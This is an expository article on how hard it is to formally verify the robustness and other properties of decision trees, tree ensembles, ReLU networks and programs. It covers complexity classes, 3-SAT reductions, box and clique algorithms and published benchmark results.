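# How hard it is to verify the behaviour of decision trees, tree ensembles, neural networks and programs

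## What it means to verify a model, and how the difficulty is measured

Formally verifying a machine-learning model means proving that it behaves as required on every input in a stated set. The practice comes from software, where engineers prove, for instance, that a program always terminates.

The difficulty of such a proof depends heavily on the model class, meaning all models of one form. It ranges from trivial for a single decision tree to impossible in general for programs. A decision tree sends an input through a chain of threshold tests ("is income above 30,000?") to a leaf that holds the answer. A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many trees by voting or adding them up; random forests and boosted trees are the main kinds. A ReLU network is a neural network whose units each compute max(0, weighted sum of their inputs). A program can be anything that runs on a computer. The differences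 in difficulty matter for a proposal in AI safety to build AI systems out of models that people can read directly, since part of the proposal's appeal is the hope that readable models can also be checked.

### One question about one image

Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits labels a 28 × 28-pixel greyscale image as a 3. Can altering the image by at most ε change that label?

The obvious way to find out whether small changes can flip the label is to test altered versions of the image. Suppose each of its 784 pixels has 256 brightness levels and may move by up to 8 levels either way. There are then up to $17^{784}$ altered versions, a 965-digit number. If a tester draws a million of them at random and none flips the label, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million do. That may well be good enough for random camera noise. But the number of versions that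 flip the label could still have 960 digits, and someone deliberately searching for one needs to find only one.

Adversarial attacks are algorithms that search for a small change to the input that flips the model's decision. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, relate attacks to proofs through $r^*$, the size of the smallest change that flips the decision. An attack that succeeds with a change of size 0.3 shows that $r^*$ is at most 0.3. An attack that fails doesn't give a lower bound, because a better attack might have succeeded. Verification does give a lower bound, by proving, for example, that no change of size up to 0.1 can flip the decision. An algorithm that can answer the yes/no question of whether any change of size up to ε flips the decision, for any given ε, can also find $r^*$ to any desired precision by repeatedly halving the interval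 that contains it, so little is lost by studying only the yes/no question.

### Properties, balls and verifiers

Robustness, in the sense of the digit example, means that changing a given input by up to a stated amount never changes the model's decision. It is a behavioural property, which is a statement about what a model outputs over a set of inputs, whatever its internal structure. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) lists several others. A fairness property requires that two loan applicants who differ only in sensitive features, such as gender, get the same decision. An equivalence property requires that two networks agree on every input in some set, which would let an engineer safely replace a large network with a small one.

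"A change of at most ε" needs a way to measure change, and two are common. Write $x$ for the original input and $x'$ for the altered one, each with $d$ features. The L-infinity ball around $x$ contains every $x'$ with

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon,$$

so each feature may move by ε independently of the rest. The L1 ball, which Bollig uses under the name Manhattan distance, contains every $x'$ with

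$$\sum_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon,$$

so all the features share one budget. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, the L-infinity ball lets all 784 pixels shift by 0.1 at once, a total change of 78.4. The L1 ball allows a total of 0.1. For the same ε the L1 ball lies inside the L-infinity ball, so a proof for the L-infinity ball covers both. The shapes differ too: the L-infinity ball is a box with $2^d$ corners, while the L1 ball is a diamond-like body with only $2d$.

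Any behavioural property raises two questions. The violation question is whether some input breaks the property, and the safety question is whether the property holds on every input. The answers are always opposite, so an algorithm that settles one question settles both. A single bad input proves that the answer to the violation question is yes, and anyone can confirm this by running the model on it, but there is no similarly obvious evidence for a yes to the safety question.

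A verifier is a program that tries to answer these questions. It is sound if it never reports that an unsafe model is safe, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches the right answer. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, even though it never settles a question. A test script that reports "safe" after a million passes is not sound. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete because they compute a relaxation, which is a simpler over-approximation of the model's possible outputs. If the over-approximation contains no bad output, the model is safe. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the real model might never produce that output. Chen and colleagues explain that relaxations are attractive because exact verification takes more computation, since an exact verifier has to solve an optimisation problem to its global optimum.

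### Satisfiability and the complexity classes

Complexity theory measures difficulty by how running time grows with the size $n$ of the problem. A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in time bounded by a polynomial, such as $n$ or $n^3$, rather than an exponential such as $2^n$. P is the class of tractable yes/no problems.

NP consists of the yes/no problems where every yes has a short piece of evidence that a machine can check in polynomial time. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, use Sudoku to convey the idea: filling in the grid can be painstaking, while checking a finished grid takes seconds. The standard example in the field is 3-SAT. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, who co-writes a blog on the subject, describes it in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) as the problem of deciding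 whether a certain kind of logical formula can come out true. The formula is an AND of clauses, and each clause is an OR of three variables or their negations. Here is one with three variables:

$$(x \lor y \lor z) \land (\lnot x \lor \lnot y \lor z) \land (x \lor \lnot y \lor \lnot z)$$

Every clause holds when $z$ is true and the other two variables are false. That assignment is the evidence, and checking it takes one pass over the formula.

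Three variables have eight possible assignments, and each clause here excludes exactly one of them. The first clause, for example, excludes "all false". The three clauses together leave five assignments. Adding the other five possible clauses on these variables excludes those too, which makes the formula unsatisfiable. The full table of eight rows proves this, but with 300 variables the table would have about $2 \times 10^{90}$ rows. Shorter proofs exist, but nobody knows whether every unsatisfiable formula has one whose length is bounded by a polynomial in the size of the formula. Deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable belongs to coNP, the class of problems where every "no" answer has short evidence.

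Deciding whether some input violates the property is in NP, and deciding whether no input does is in coNP, provided that the model runs in polynomial time and that, whenever a violating input exists, there is one of polynomial length.

A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP translates into it. 3-SAT and many thousands of other problems are NP-complete. A fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all of them, as Fortnow explains in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP problem, which is still open, though most computer scientists expect that none does. coNP-complete problems are the complements of NP-complete ones, and they too have a polynomial-time algorithm only if P = NP.

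This clears up an apparent disagreement in the literature. Chen and colleagues describe robustness verification of tree ensembles as NP-complete, while Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that checking several properties of ReLU networks is coNP-complete. The difficulty is of the same kind, and the labels differ because Chen and colleagues pose the violation question while Wurm poses the safety question.

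The tool behind all such results is the reduction: a fast translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. The formula above, for instance, turns into three inequalities over variables that may only be 0 or 1:

$$x + y + z \ge 1$$
$$(1-x) + (1-y) + z \ge 1$$
$$x + (1-y) + (1-z) \ge 1$$

The inequalities have a solution exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and any 3-SAT formula can be translated this way. A fast solver for such systems would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, so solving them is at least as hard as solving 3-SAT. Wurm shows that verification is hard in the same way, by translating 3-SAT into a verification problem with a ReLU network that counts the satisfied clauses of a formula. Several verifiers translate in the opposite direction, from a verification problem into formulas or inequalities, which lets them run an existing solver on the model but does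 not show that verification is hard.

Some questions about models are harder still:

- The second level of the polynomial hierarchy contains questions with a "for all" nested inside a "there is", such as "is there a trigger that makes the model misbehave on every input?" Wurm places one form of backdoor detection there.
- PSPACE contains whatever an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.
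- NEXP is the analogue of NP with exponentially long evidence and exponential time to check it. Its complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm even if P = NP.
- A problem is undecidable if no algorithm solves it for all instances, however long it runs. Rice's theorem puts every non-trivial question about what a program computes in this category.

Calling a problem undecidable is a much stronger claim than calling it hard, because it means that no algorithm can solve every case. For ReLU networks, Bollig proves that an algorithm can check any property stated with linear inequalities, logical connectives and quantifiers over real numbers, though it may take far too long.

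### NP-complete does not mean exponential

If P ≠ NP, an NP-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, but it may still have one that is faster than exponential. Many published lower bounds relied on a stronger conjecture, the exponential-time hypothesis, which is that for some fixed $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs $2^{cn}$ steps on formulas with $n$ variables. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a method whose running time is 2 to a power that grows more slowly than $n$, with a computer-checked proof. Lower bounds that assume the hypothesis are therefore no longer supported, though results that assume only P ≠ NP are unaffected.

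The refutation has changed nothing in practice so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from OpenAI's own parameters that the version of its algorithm with the best bound simply tries every assignment on any formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula large enough to reach that threshold. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, a method that practical satisfiability solvers use.

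### How to read a hardness result

Hardness results concern the worst case in a class. If a question is NP-complete for ReLU networks then, assuming P ≠ NP, no algorithm answers it quickly for every ReLU network. A particular trained network may still be easy to verify. Fortnow makes the same point about satisfiability, noting that P ≠ NP is compatible with solvers that work well on the problems people care about.

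How reassuring this is depends on how unusual the hard cases are. Wurm reports a result by Soltanalian which suggests that they do not depend on exactly tuned weights. Soltanalian adds random noise to every weight and bias of a ReLU network and shows that no sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time on the noisy networks, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently. Whether training produces such hard networks is an empirical question that no theorem about the whole class can settle.

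Difficulty is measured relative to the size of the model's description, which can mislead when comparing classes of model. For example, any model with 30 yes/no inputs can be written as a complete table of inputs and outputs, with about 1.07 billion rows. Checking a property such as "the output is never 7" then takes linear time, since it needs only one pass through the table, but verification is no easier because the table is so large. Likewise, a fast algorithm for decision trees may not make verification easier if the tree needed for the task is very large.

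A proof covers only the property in its specification. For example, a classifier that labels every image a 3 is perfectly robust. A proof of robustness around a thousand test images doesn't cover the next image, or a test image rotated by a few degrees if the rotation changes some pixel's value by more than ε. People would most like to prove that an image classifier recognises dogs as dogs, but that requires an exact definition of which pictures show a dog, which would largely remove the need for the network. Bollig points out that nobody knows how to state this property formally.

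### The robustness question in four model classes

The table shows the computational complexity of the violation question for robustness in an L-infinity ball. Chen and colleagues give the algorithm for single trees and cite earlier proofs for tree ensembles and ReLU networks. The entry for programs follows from Rice's theorem.

| Model class | Can a change of at most ε flip the decision? | Best one can hope for across the whole class |
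|---|---|---|
| Single decision trees | In P | An exact answer in time proportional to the number of nodes |
| Tree ensembles | NP-complete | No polynomial-time method unless P = NP |
| ReLU networks | NP-complete | No polynomial-time method unless P = NP |
| Arbitrary programs | Undecidable | No algorithm that works for every program |

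## Single decision trees and linear models

A short program can compute the exact robustness of a single decision tree in one pass over its nodes, and a formula gives it for a linear model. Both classes are therefore relatively easy to verify. Some other questions about them are hard, but these mostly differ between the two classes.

### The box algorithm

In the algorithm of Chen and colleagues, every leaf of the tree owns a box of inputs. Each test on the path from the root to the leaf puts an upper or lower limit on one feature, and the inputs that meet all these limits are exactly the ones that end up at that leaf. With $d$ features, the box of a node has the form

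$$(l_1, r_1] \times (l_2, r_2] \times \dots \times (l_d, r_d].$$

The root's box has no limits. If a node tests whether $x_t \le \eta$, each child has the same box as the node, except that one limit on feature $t$ may be tighter. The left child's upper limit is the smaller of $\eta$ and the node's upper limit, and the right child's lower limit is the larger of $\eta$ and the node's lower limit.

The algorithm then measures how far the given input $x$ is from each box. The gap in feature $t$ is

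$$g_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } l_t < x_t \le r_t \\ x_t - r_t & \text{if } x_t > r_t \\ l_t - x_t & \text{if } x_t \le l_t. \end{cases}$$

In an L-infinity ball the features move independently, so the distance from $x$ to the box is the largest of its $d$ gaps. The radius $r^*$ is the smallest distance to any box whose label differs from the label of $x$.

Suppose a tree's root tests whether $x_1 \le 5$. Inputs that pass go to the left child, which tests whether $x_2 \le 3$ and sends them to leaf A if they pass and leaf B if they fail. Inputs that fail the root test go to the right child, which is another leaf labelled B. The input (4, 1) passes both tests, so its label is A.

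| Leaf | Inputs that reach it | Change needed from (4, 1) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x_1 \le 5$ and $x_2 \le 3$ | None | 0 |
| B (left) | $x_1 \le 5$ and $x_2 > 3$ | Raise $x_2$ by 2 | 2 |
| B (right) | $x_1 > 5$ | Raise $x_1$ by 1 | 1 |

The nearest B box is at distance 1, so the radius is 1. An increase of exactly 1 takes $x_1$ to 5, which still passes the test, but any larger increase reaches the box. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, handle this by adding a tiny constant whenever a feature has to rise above a threshold. They also explain that the method works for other measures of change, including L1, where the distance to a box is the sum of the gaps. If a B leaf required both $x_1 > 5$ and $x_2 > 3$, its L-infinity distance from (4, 1) would be 2 and its L1 distance 3.

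For a tree with $n$ nodes, computing all the boxes takes time proportional to $nd$, written O($nd$), because each node's box has $d$ intervals. Chen and colleagues also give an O($n$) version, which walks through the tree depth-first and keeps only the current box, changing one interval at each step down and restoring it on the way back up. It also tracks the distance from $x$ to the current box. Intervals only shrink on the way down, so the new distance is the larger of the old distance and the gap between $x$ and the interval for the feature just tested. At each leaf with a different label, the algorithm compares this distance with the smallest one found so far. For a tree with 1,000 nodes on 784-pixel images, the two versions take roughly 784,000 and 1,000 steps.

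All this works because the leaves divide the input space into non-overlapping boxes that a program can list. The output is constant within each box, and a binary tree with $n$ nodes has only $(n+1)/2$ leaves, so a program can cover infinitely many inputs by checking a short list of boxes. Tree ensembles lose this advantage because an input lies in one box of every tree, and the number of overlapping combinations can grow exponentially with the number of trees.

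The same list can be used to check other properties. In *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) require, among other things, that a model's outputs in safety-critical software stay within a stated range. For a single tree, checking this only means reading the value at each leaf. Chen and colleagues point out that any box can replace the ball. For example, we can check whether one pixel alone could change an image's label by varying that pixel over all its values, holding the others fixed, and finding which leaves' boxes the resulting line crosses.

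### Linear models

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds a constant, and answers yes if the total $w \cdot x + b$ is at least zero. To flip the decision, an attacker has to move the total by $|w \cdot x + b|$. If every feature may move by ε, the attacker moves each one in its harmful direction, which shifts the total by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With a shared L1 budget, the best attack spends everything on the feature with the largest absolute weight. This gives the two radii:

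$$r^*_\infty = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\sum_i |w_i|} \qquad\qquad r^*_1 = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\max_i |w_i|}$$

With weights 3 and −1, constant −2 and the input (4, 1), the total is 9. The L-infinity radius is 9/4 = 2.25. Lowering $x_1$ to 1.75 and raising $x_2$ to 3.25 brings the total to zero. The L1 radius is 9/3 = 3. If features have limits, as pixel brightness does, the formulas need a correction, but each feature still contributes separately, so the worst case is still easy to compute.

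### Binary decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram is like a decision tree, except that several edges can lead into the same node. Each internal node tests one yes/no feature. Merging branches in this way can make the diagram much smaller than a tree. To decide whether an odd number of 30 features are on, a decision tree has to test every feature on every path, so it needs $2^{30}$ leaves, about 1.07 billion. A diagram that tests the features in order needs only 61 nodes, because it has at most two per level, one for "odd so far" and one for "even so far".

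This small diagram has a billion paths, so listing boxes is impractical, but a bottom-up calculation can replace the list. For example, it can find the smallest number of features of an input $x$ that someone has to flip to change the output. Each leaf with the changed output gets a value of 0, and each leaf with the original output gets an infinite value. The calculation then works upwards, giving each node either the value of the child that $x$ would go to or 1 plus the value of the other child, whichever is smaller. The value at the root is the answer.

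The calculation is only correct if the diagram is free, meaning that no path tests the same feature twice. Otherwise a path might need a feature to be on at one node and off at another, and no input could follow it. Without this restriction, verification is already NP-complete. Any 3-SAT formula can be turned into a diagram with three nodes per clause. The diagram tests the clause's three parts in turn, moves to the next clause as soon as one is true, and outputs "false" if none is. The three-clause formula from the previous section becomes nine test nodes and two leaves. The diagram outputs "true" for some input exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so a fast way to verify that a diagram never outputs "true" would also be a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

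### The question matters as much as the class

People often say that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) looked for a formal version of this claim in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They considered models with yes/no features and a yes/no output, and questions about a model's decision on a particular input. For a given question, they call one class of models "strictly more c-interpretable" than another if the question lies in some complexity class for the first and is hard for a strictly larger complexity class for the second. If P ≠ NP, for example, trees are strictly more c-interpretable than networks for any question that is in P for trees and NP-hard for networks.

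They compare free binary decision diagrams, which include decision trees, with perceptrons, which are linear classifiers, and with ReLU networks.

| Query | Free binary decision diagrams | Perceptrons | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that flip the output | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete, already for decision trees | P | Complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
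| Check a proposed sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The fewest-changes query is the robustness question again, since the number of flipped yes/no features is their L1 distance.

A sufficient reason is a set of the input's features that settles the output whatever values the other features take. In an example from Barceló and colleagues, an automated journal editor rejects any paper that has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, so those two features are a sufficient reason for the rejection. Smaller reasons are more informative, so the query is to find the smallest one.

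Counting completions means fixing some features and counting the ways to fill in the rest that lead to a yes. Dividing this count by the total number of completions gives the probability of a yes when the remaining features are chosen uniformly at random. #P is the counting counterpart of NP, and its standard example is counting the assignments that satisfy a formula.

A linear model with four features shows why the first two queries are easy for perceptrons. Suppose the weights are 5, 3, 2 and 1, the constant is −4, and all four features are on, so the total is 7 and the answer is yes. The fastest way to flip the answer is to switch off the features with the largest weights, and here it takes two. The fastest way to guarantee the answer is to keep the features with the largest weights on, and here the first is enough, since 5 − 4 is positive. Sorting the weights therefore solves both problems.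 It doesn't solve counting, because the count depends on which combinations of weights add up to at least 4. Here 11 of the 16 inputs do, which I found by checking the combinations. Barceló and colleagues prove that counting is hard in general by translating a knapsack-counting problem into it. They also show that counting is tractable for perceptrons with small whole-number weights, and that a fast algorithm can approximate the count as closely as desired for any perceptron. Under standard assumptions, neither result extends to neural networks.

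For decision trees, by contrast, counting is easy and finding a smallest sufficient reason is hard. The leaves don't overlap, so a program can count inputs by adding up $2^{n-k}$ for each leaf whose path tests $k$ of $n$ features. The difficulty with sufficient reasons comes from the leaves with the opposite output. Each of these leaves has a list of features on which the input disagrees with the path to it. The shortest list answers the fewest-changes query, but a sufficient reason must contain at least one feature from every list, because otherwise some completion would reach the leaf in question. In the worked example above, the lists for the input (4, 1) are {$x_2$} and {$x_1$}, so changing one feature flips the decision, but a sufficient reason needs both. Finding the shortest list takes one pass, while finding the smallest set that contains a feature from every list is a classic NP-complete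 problem.

Whether trees or linear models are easier to verify depends on the query. They are equally hard on two of the four queries, linear models are easier on the smallest sufficient reason, and trees are easier on counting. Networks are never easier than either, though on counting they are no harder than linear models by this measure. The table doesn't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, because the queries are already hard for networks with a few layers. Using a finer theory and assuming an additional conjecture, Barceló and colleagues do find a difference in difficulty on the fewest-changes query, for example between networks of 6 and 36 layers whose weights have few digits.

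Most definitions of interpretability refer to people and are subjective. Barceló and colleagues study only how far a formal notion agrees with folk wisdom, and they don't claim that it is the right definition. They add that the ranking depends on the chosen queries and that worst-case complexity may not reflect practice. Size is another reason for caution, because a tree with a million nodes is unreadable but still belongs to a "more interpretable" class.

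### How hard is the hard case for trees?

The NP-completeness result for sufficient reasons applies only to finding the smallest one. It is easier to find a reason from which no feature can be dropped. A program can start with all the features and discard them one at a time, as long as the rest remain sufficient. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) lists this task as polynomial for single trees. The resulting reason may be much longer than necessary. Suppose a model outputs yes if two particular features are both on, or if ten others are all on. For an input with all twelve on, a program that happens to discard those two first ends with a reason of ten features, although two would have been enough.

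Brute force can also find short reasons. With 50 features, there are only about 21,000 sets of up to three, and each is fast to check, but there are about 10 billion sets of ten. Ordyniak and colleagues show that, unless a standard conjecture of parameterized complexity is false, no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth, in which the number of features is raised to a power that depends on the length of the reason.

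Rule-based models that look as readable as trees can be harder to check. A decision set is a collection of if-then rules with a default answer for inputs that no rule covers. Ordyniak and colleagues find that, for decision sets, it is hard to compute even a reason from which no feature can be dropped. This is because a decision set can encode a 3-SAT formula. Each clause becomes a rule that rejects the inputs violating it, so "$x$ or $y$ or $z$" becomes "if $x$, $y$ and $z$ are all off, reject", and the default is "accept". The rules accept some input exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Verifying that a decision set never accepts is therefore coNP-complete, even if no rule has more than three conditions. The rules can overlap, so a program can't check them one by one, as it can with the leaves of a tree.

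### Questions about the whole model

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) studies the same kinds of question for all inputs at once. A global sufficient reason is a set of features that determines the output for every input, so the other features never affect the output. Finding the smallest such set is in P for free binary decision diagrams and coNP-complete for perceptrons. This is the reverse of the ranking for individual decisions, where perceptrons are easier.

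A global sufficient reason is a set of features whose values always determine a model's output. Bassan and colleagues prove that a model whose output varies has exactly one such set from which no feature can be removed, and that it consists of the features that matter for at least one input. A program can therefore find this set by testing each feature separately instead of searching through combinations of features. The test is easy for a tree. A feature matters if two leaves with different outputs have paths that conflict on that feature and no other, so the program only has to check all pairs of leaves.

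For perceptrons, the same test contains the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the whole numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ add up to exactly $T$. Consider the classifier that says yes when

$$x_0 + 2a_1x_1 + \dots + 2a_nx_n \ge 2T + 1.$$

The feature $x_0$ can change the output only if the other terms add up to exactly $2T$, which happens when the chosen numbers sum to $T$. Subset-sum is NP-complete, so deciding whether a feature never matters is coNP-complete. If the features can take any real value, the problem is easy, because every feature with a nonzero weight then matters for some input.

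This result about explanations is also a result about verification. If $x_0$ is an applicant's gender, "$x_0$ never matters" is the fairness property from the previous section. With yes/no features, this property is easy to check for a tree but hard in the worst case for a linear model, even though the linear model has the simpler formula.

A reason that must hold in every case is often long, so researchers also study reasons that hold with some probability, say 90%. These are harder to find even for trees, because adding a feature to a reason can make it less likely to hold. Suppose a model outputs yes unless $x_1$ is on and $x_2$ is off, and the input has both on. If both features are random, the output is yes with probability 0.75, but fixing $x_1$ as on lowers this to 0.5. Discarding features one at a time can therefore stop too early, and finding a probabilistic reason with no droppable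 feature is NP-hard for trees. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, show that fixing another feature never lowers the probability if it is averaged over all inputs. In the example, fixing $x_1$ raises that average from 0.625 to 0.75. For trees with independent features, discarding features one at a time then works in polynomial time. It also works for networks if the average is over a finite data set, but the guarantee then covers only that data set, which is far weaker than a proof about every input.

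Other questions remain hard for trees. One is whether some setting of certain features forces a yes, whatever the values of the others. A backdoor trigger is such a setting. Wurm places one version of the problem for ReLU networks at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) prove in *ExplAIner* that the problem is NP-complete for decision trees. A program can easily check a proposed trigger by cutting the branches that contradict it and looking at the remaining leaves, but there may be exponentially many triggers to try. Questions that alternate more times between "there is" and "for all" can be harder still. For every level of the polynomial hierarchy, Arenas and colleagues construct a fixed query that is hard for that level on single decision trees.

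They respond with a restricted query language, also called ExplAIner, that can express sufficient reasons, fewest changes and several other notions. A program can answer any fixed yes/no query in it with a fixed number of calls to a satisfiability solver. The language works for any class of models, including trees and some kinds of logical circuit, for which a program can quickly decide whether all completions of a partly filled-in input get the same output. Deciding this is the safety question for a box of inputs, so the classes that are easy to verify in this sense are also the ones for which a satisfiability solver can handle the harder queries.

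## Random forests and boosted trees

A single decision tree is easy to verify but often not accurate enough, so practitioners usually combine many. A random forest trains each tree on a random sample of the data and takes a vote or an average of their outputs. Boosted trees are trained one after another, each fitted to the remaining errors of the earlier ones, and their outputs are added up. Verifying robustness takes linear time for a single tree but is NP-complete for a combination of trees.

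### How combining trees makes verification hard

Every input reaches one leaf in each tree, and the ensemble's output depends on the combination of leaves. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have $8^{100}$ combinations, about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Many of these are impossible. For example, if one tree outputs 1 only when $x_1 > 5$ and another outputs 1 only when $x_1 \le 5$, no input makes both output 1. A verifier has to work out which combinations an input can reach, and this is as hard as solving 3-SAT.

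The proof translates each clause of a formula into one small tree. For the clause "$x$ or not $y$ or not $z$", the tree tests $x$ and outputs 1 if $x$ is on. Otherwise it tests $y$ and outputs 1 if $y$ is off. Otherwise it tests $z$, and outputs 1 if $z$ is off and 0 if $z$ is on. The sum of the outputs is the number of clauses that hold, so for a formula with $m$ clauses it equals $m$ exactly when the input satisfies the formula.

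The three-clause formula from the first section gives a sum of 3 when only $z$ is on, and 2 when everything is off. For the unsatisfiable eight-clause version, the trees sum to 7 on every input. Any seven of the eight trees can output 1 on the same input, so a verifier that examined only seven trees at a time would never detect that a sum of 8 is impossible.

To turn this into a question about robustness, let the features take any real value and count as on when they exceed 0.5. Start from the input where every feature is 0.5, and so off, and let the ensemble answer yes if the sum is above $m - 0.5$. For any ε greater than zero, an attacker confined to the L-infinity ball of radius ε around this input can switch on any set of features. If the formula holds with every feature off, we already know it is satisfiable. Otherwise the ensemble's starting answer is no, and the attacker can flip it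 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A fast exact verifier would therefore solve 3-SAT, however small ε is.

The original proof, in Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph's *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015), also uses one tree per clause, but the leaf for a false clause outputs $-m$ and every other leaf outputs 1. If all clauses hold, the total is $m$. If any clause fails, its tree outputs $-m$ and the others add at most $m - 1$, so the total is at most $-1$. This suits boosted trees, which usually classify by whether the total is above zero.

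The version with 0 and 1 needs an unusual threshold, but it is easier to adapt. Adding $m - 1$ trees that always vote no makes it work for a forest that decides by majority vote. A majority is then $m$ of the $2m - 1$ votes, so the forest outputs yes only if every clause tree votes yes. Counting clauses also shows that trees with two tests on each path are already hard to verify, because it is NP-complete to decide whether some assignment satisfies at least a given number of two-part clauses. Each of these trees is easy to read on its own, and the difficulty comes from the number of trees that share features.

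### Exact solvers and overlapping boxes

Kantchelian and colleagues also showed how to find the smallest successful attack with a standard solver. They translate the ensemble into a mixed-integer linear program, a system of linear inequalities where some variables must be whole numbers. One variable for each test records whether the input passes it, and one for each leaf records whether the input reaches it. The inequalities require the tests to be consistent (an input with $x_1 \le 3$ also has $x_1 \le 5$), exactly one leaf to be selected per tree, and the total to be on the wrong side of zero. The solver looks for the smallest change to the input that satisfies all the inequalities. The answer is exact, but the running time can grow exponentially.

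Chen and colleagues turn the problem into a search in a graph. The nodes are the leaves, from all the trees, whose boxes the attacker can reach, and a line joins two leaves if their boxes overlap. A clique is a set of nodes that are all joined to one another. Boxes of leaves in the same tree never overlap, so a clique has at most one leaf from each tree. In an ensemble of $K$ trees, an attack exists exactly when some clique of $K$ leaves has values that add up to the opposite decision.

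This works because if every two boxes in a set overlap, all the boxes share a point. On any one feature, each box is an interval. The interval with the highest lower limit overlaps the one with the lowest upper limit, so the highest lower limit is below the lowest upper limit, and every interval contains the values between them. Choosing one of these values for each feature gives a point that lies in every box. Most shapes lack this property. Three discs, for example, can overlap in pairs without all sharing a point. The argument also covers L-infinity balls, which are boxes, but not L1 balls, which aren't.

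For $K$ trees with at most $n$ leaves each and $d$ features, Chen and colleagues show that exact verification takes

$$\min\{O(n^K),\ O((2Kn)^d)\}$$

steps. The $n^K$ term counts the ways to choose one leaf from each tree. The other term is smaller when there are few features. The trees have fewer than $Kn$ thresholds between them, which cut each feature's range into at most $Kn$ pieces and the whole input space into at most $(Kn)^d$ cells, and the output is constant within each cell. Verification is therefore tractable if either the number of trees or the number of features stays fixed. The fixed number has to be very small to be of practical use, though. For 100 trees with eight leaves each, $(2Kn)^d$ is about 4 billion with three features and $10^{32}$ with ten.

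For larger ensembles, Chen and colleagues compute a bound. The simplest bound adds up the worst reachable leaf of each tree and ignores conflicts between trees. This is fast and sound but often too pessimistic. To tighten the bound, their algorithm merges small groups of trees, turning each group into one larger tree. Each leaf of the larger tree is a box where leaves from all the trees in the group overlap. Merging the groups tightens the bound further, and merging everything gives the exact answer but takes exponential time. The method does badly on the eight-clause example, where the bound stays at 8 for single trees, pairs and groups of four, and falls to the true maximum of 7 only at the last merge.

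Trained ensembles are usually much easier to verify. Chen and colleagues tested a boosted ensemble of 200 trees, trained for robustness, on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. They proved that 78% of the test images keep their correct label at ε = 0.2, which lets every pixel shift by up to 51 of its 256 brightness levels. Their method took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about 10 minutes for the mixed-integer method. Some of the other 22% may also be robust, because the method gives only a lower bound on the radius $r^*$. The bound averaged 0.253, close to the exact average of 0.264 on a smaller sample. For an ensemble with ordinary training, the exact average was only 0.011, less than three brightness levels.

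How close the bound comes to the true radius varies with the dataset. For an ordinary ensemble on HIGGS, a physics dataset, the time per example fell from 68 minutes to 1.3 seconds, and the bound averaged 79% of the true radius. On Webspam, a spam-detection dataset, it averaged 66%. A more obvious shortcut is to let the mixed-integer program's whole-number variables take fractional values, but this did much worse. On the robust MNIST ensemble, its bound averaged 0.019, and it still took more than eight minutes per image.

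Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, used the mixed-integer method for exact verification of random forests with 5 to 125 trees and depths of 3 to 9. Verification time grew exponentially, or as a large polynomial, in both the depth and the number of trees. Using a tenth of the trees cut the time by a factor of 10 to more than 1,000, whereas linear growth would give a factor of 10. They also compared several methods of training for robustness. Verification time did not correlate with training time, and the methods that trained quickly and performed well typically produced models that took long to verify.

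### One-split trees and the measure of change

The simplest ensembles consist of decision stumps, which are trees with a single test. Each stump looks at one feature, so the total output splits into a separate contribution from each feature:

$$F(x) = g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + \dots + g_d(x_d).$$

Each $g_j$ is a step function that jumps at the thresholds for feature $j$. Features move independently in an L-infinity ball, so the exact worst case is the sum of the worst values of each $g_j$ within ε of $x_j$. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) describes how to compute this sum in polynomial time.

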